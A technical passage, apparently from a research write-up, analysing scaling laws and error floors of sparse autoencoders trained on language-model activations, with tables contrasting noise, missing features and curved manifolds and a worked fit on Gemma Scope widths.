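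The key exponents are uncertain. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for SAEs trained on the surfaces of spheres with 6 to 8 dimensions. This is close to the exponent Gao and colleagues found for Gaussian noise, so a decline this slow isn't enough to identify noise. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since only the loss on the spheres includes a sparsity penalty.

When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which is probably more realistic, the loss curve instead levelled off at around two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Common features of this kind would therefore not keep taking latents that rare features need.

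To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues looked at how often the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs fire. They found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 and took these to suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own formula the slope is −(1+α), so slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 would make α negative.

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured steeper slopes in three TopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The slopes were −1.00 to −1.20 for firing frequency and −1.03 to −1.27 for average squared activation, which matters more for the loss. If latents corresponded to true features, the slopes for squared activation would give an α between 0.03 and 0.27. At the low end, the loss from ordinary missing features would fall as slowly as noise. Both curves dropped more steeply among the least-used latents, so the slopes may not hold for features that the SAEs hadn't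 yet learned.

It is also unclear whether real SAEs spread many latents over one manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that they do in Llama 3.1 8B. Reconstructing a manifold well took many more latents than the number of dimensions containing it, and each latent responded to a small region of it. But if thousands of latents covered only a few manifolds, many should point in nearly the same direction as a neighbour. In Gemma Scope, Michaud and colleagues found only 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the SAE they examined more closely, those neighbours never fired.

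### Predictions for width and L0

The explanations make different predictions about what happens to the residual error when only one setting changes.

| Source of error | More latents, same L0 | Higher L0, same number of latents |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | Falls very slowly | Falls gradually, and faster if there are fewer dimensions |
| Gaussian noise in r directions | Disappears at about 2r latents if r active places are free | Falls to zero once about r active places are free |
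| Missing one-dimensional features | Falls at a rate set by how rare they are | Changes little once L0 exceeds the number of active features |
| One curved manifold of dimension d | Falls at a rate set mainly by d | Nearly disappears at an L0 of about d + d(d+1)/2 |

Several sources are probably present at once, and the measured effect of L0 isn't enough to distinguish them. The floor for GPT-4 falls by 6% when L0 doubles. In the random-dictionary calculation with 131,072 latents, doubling L0 from 32 to 64 reduces white noise by about a quarter in 768 dimensions and by about 8% in 4,096. The measured floor could therefore be white noise if GPT-4 has several thousand dimensions, but OpenAI has not published that number. Engels and colleagues found that nonlinear FVU also falls with L0, as it would with either noise or curvature.

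Error from curvature should have the most distinctive pattern. For a single manifold with an intrinsic dimension of 15 to 26, it should nearly disappear at an L0 between 135 and 377, whereas error from white noise should keep declining gradually. If an activation combines several curved features, however, each has its own threshold, and the total error could fall smoothly.

### Too few widths to identify a floor

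Most layers don't have enough SAEs to estimate a floor. At a fixed L0, the scaling law has three unknowns (A, α and B). Gemma Scope has only two widths at 62 of the 68 layers that Zaher and colleagues studied, so any floor from zero to just below the lower of the two losses fits perfectly.

Layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B has autoencoders of more widths, so we can use it to check what a fit to only two widths would miss. Engels and colleagues' fitted curve for that layer gives an FVU of 0.311 at 16,384 latents and 0.251 at 131,072. Each of the four floors below is consistent with both values.

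| Assumed floor | Implied exponent | Predicted FVU at 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.202 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.208 |
| 0.186 | 0.32 | 0.219 |
| 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.242 |

Even at eight times the larger width, the predictions with no floor and with a floor of 0.186 differ by only 0.017. Incomplete training could produce a difference of that size. The Gemma Scope SAEs with about a million latents trained on 16 billion tokens, four times as many as the SAEs with 16,384 latents. According to the rule that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4, they would have needed about 60 billion tokens to reach the same stage of training. Undertraining a wide SAE leaves its loss higher than it could be, which flattens the curve and raises the estimated floor. This affects the estimates of Engels and Zaher, because both groups used Gemma Scope.

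Zaher and colleagues reduced the problem by dropping points that broke the expected pattern, such as a wider SAE with a higher loss. They removed 19 of 212 points, mostly at the two largest widths. They then compared the scaling law with three other formulas, including a sum of two power laws with no floor. The law with a floor scored best at five of the six layers on the Akaike information criterion, which favours a close fit and few parameters. But this is weak evidence for a true floor. In the earlier example, where the loss was a sum of two power laws, the law with a floor fitted to within 0.0002 with one parameter fewer. With even slight measurement error, it would score better there too, although no floor exists.
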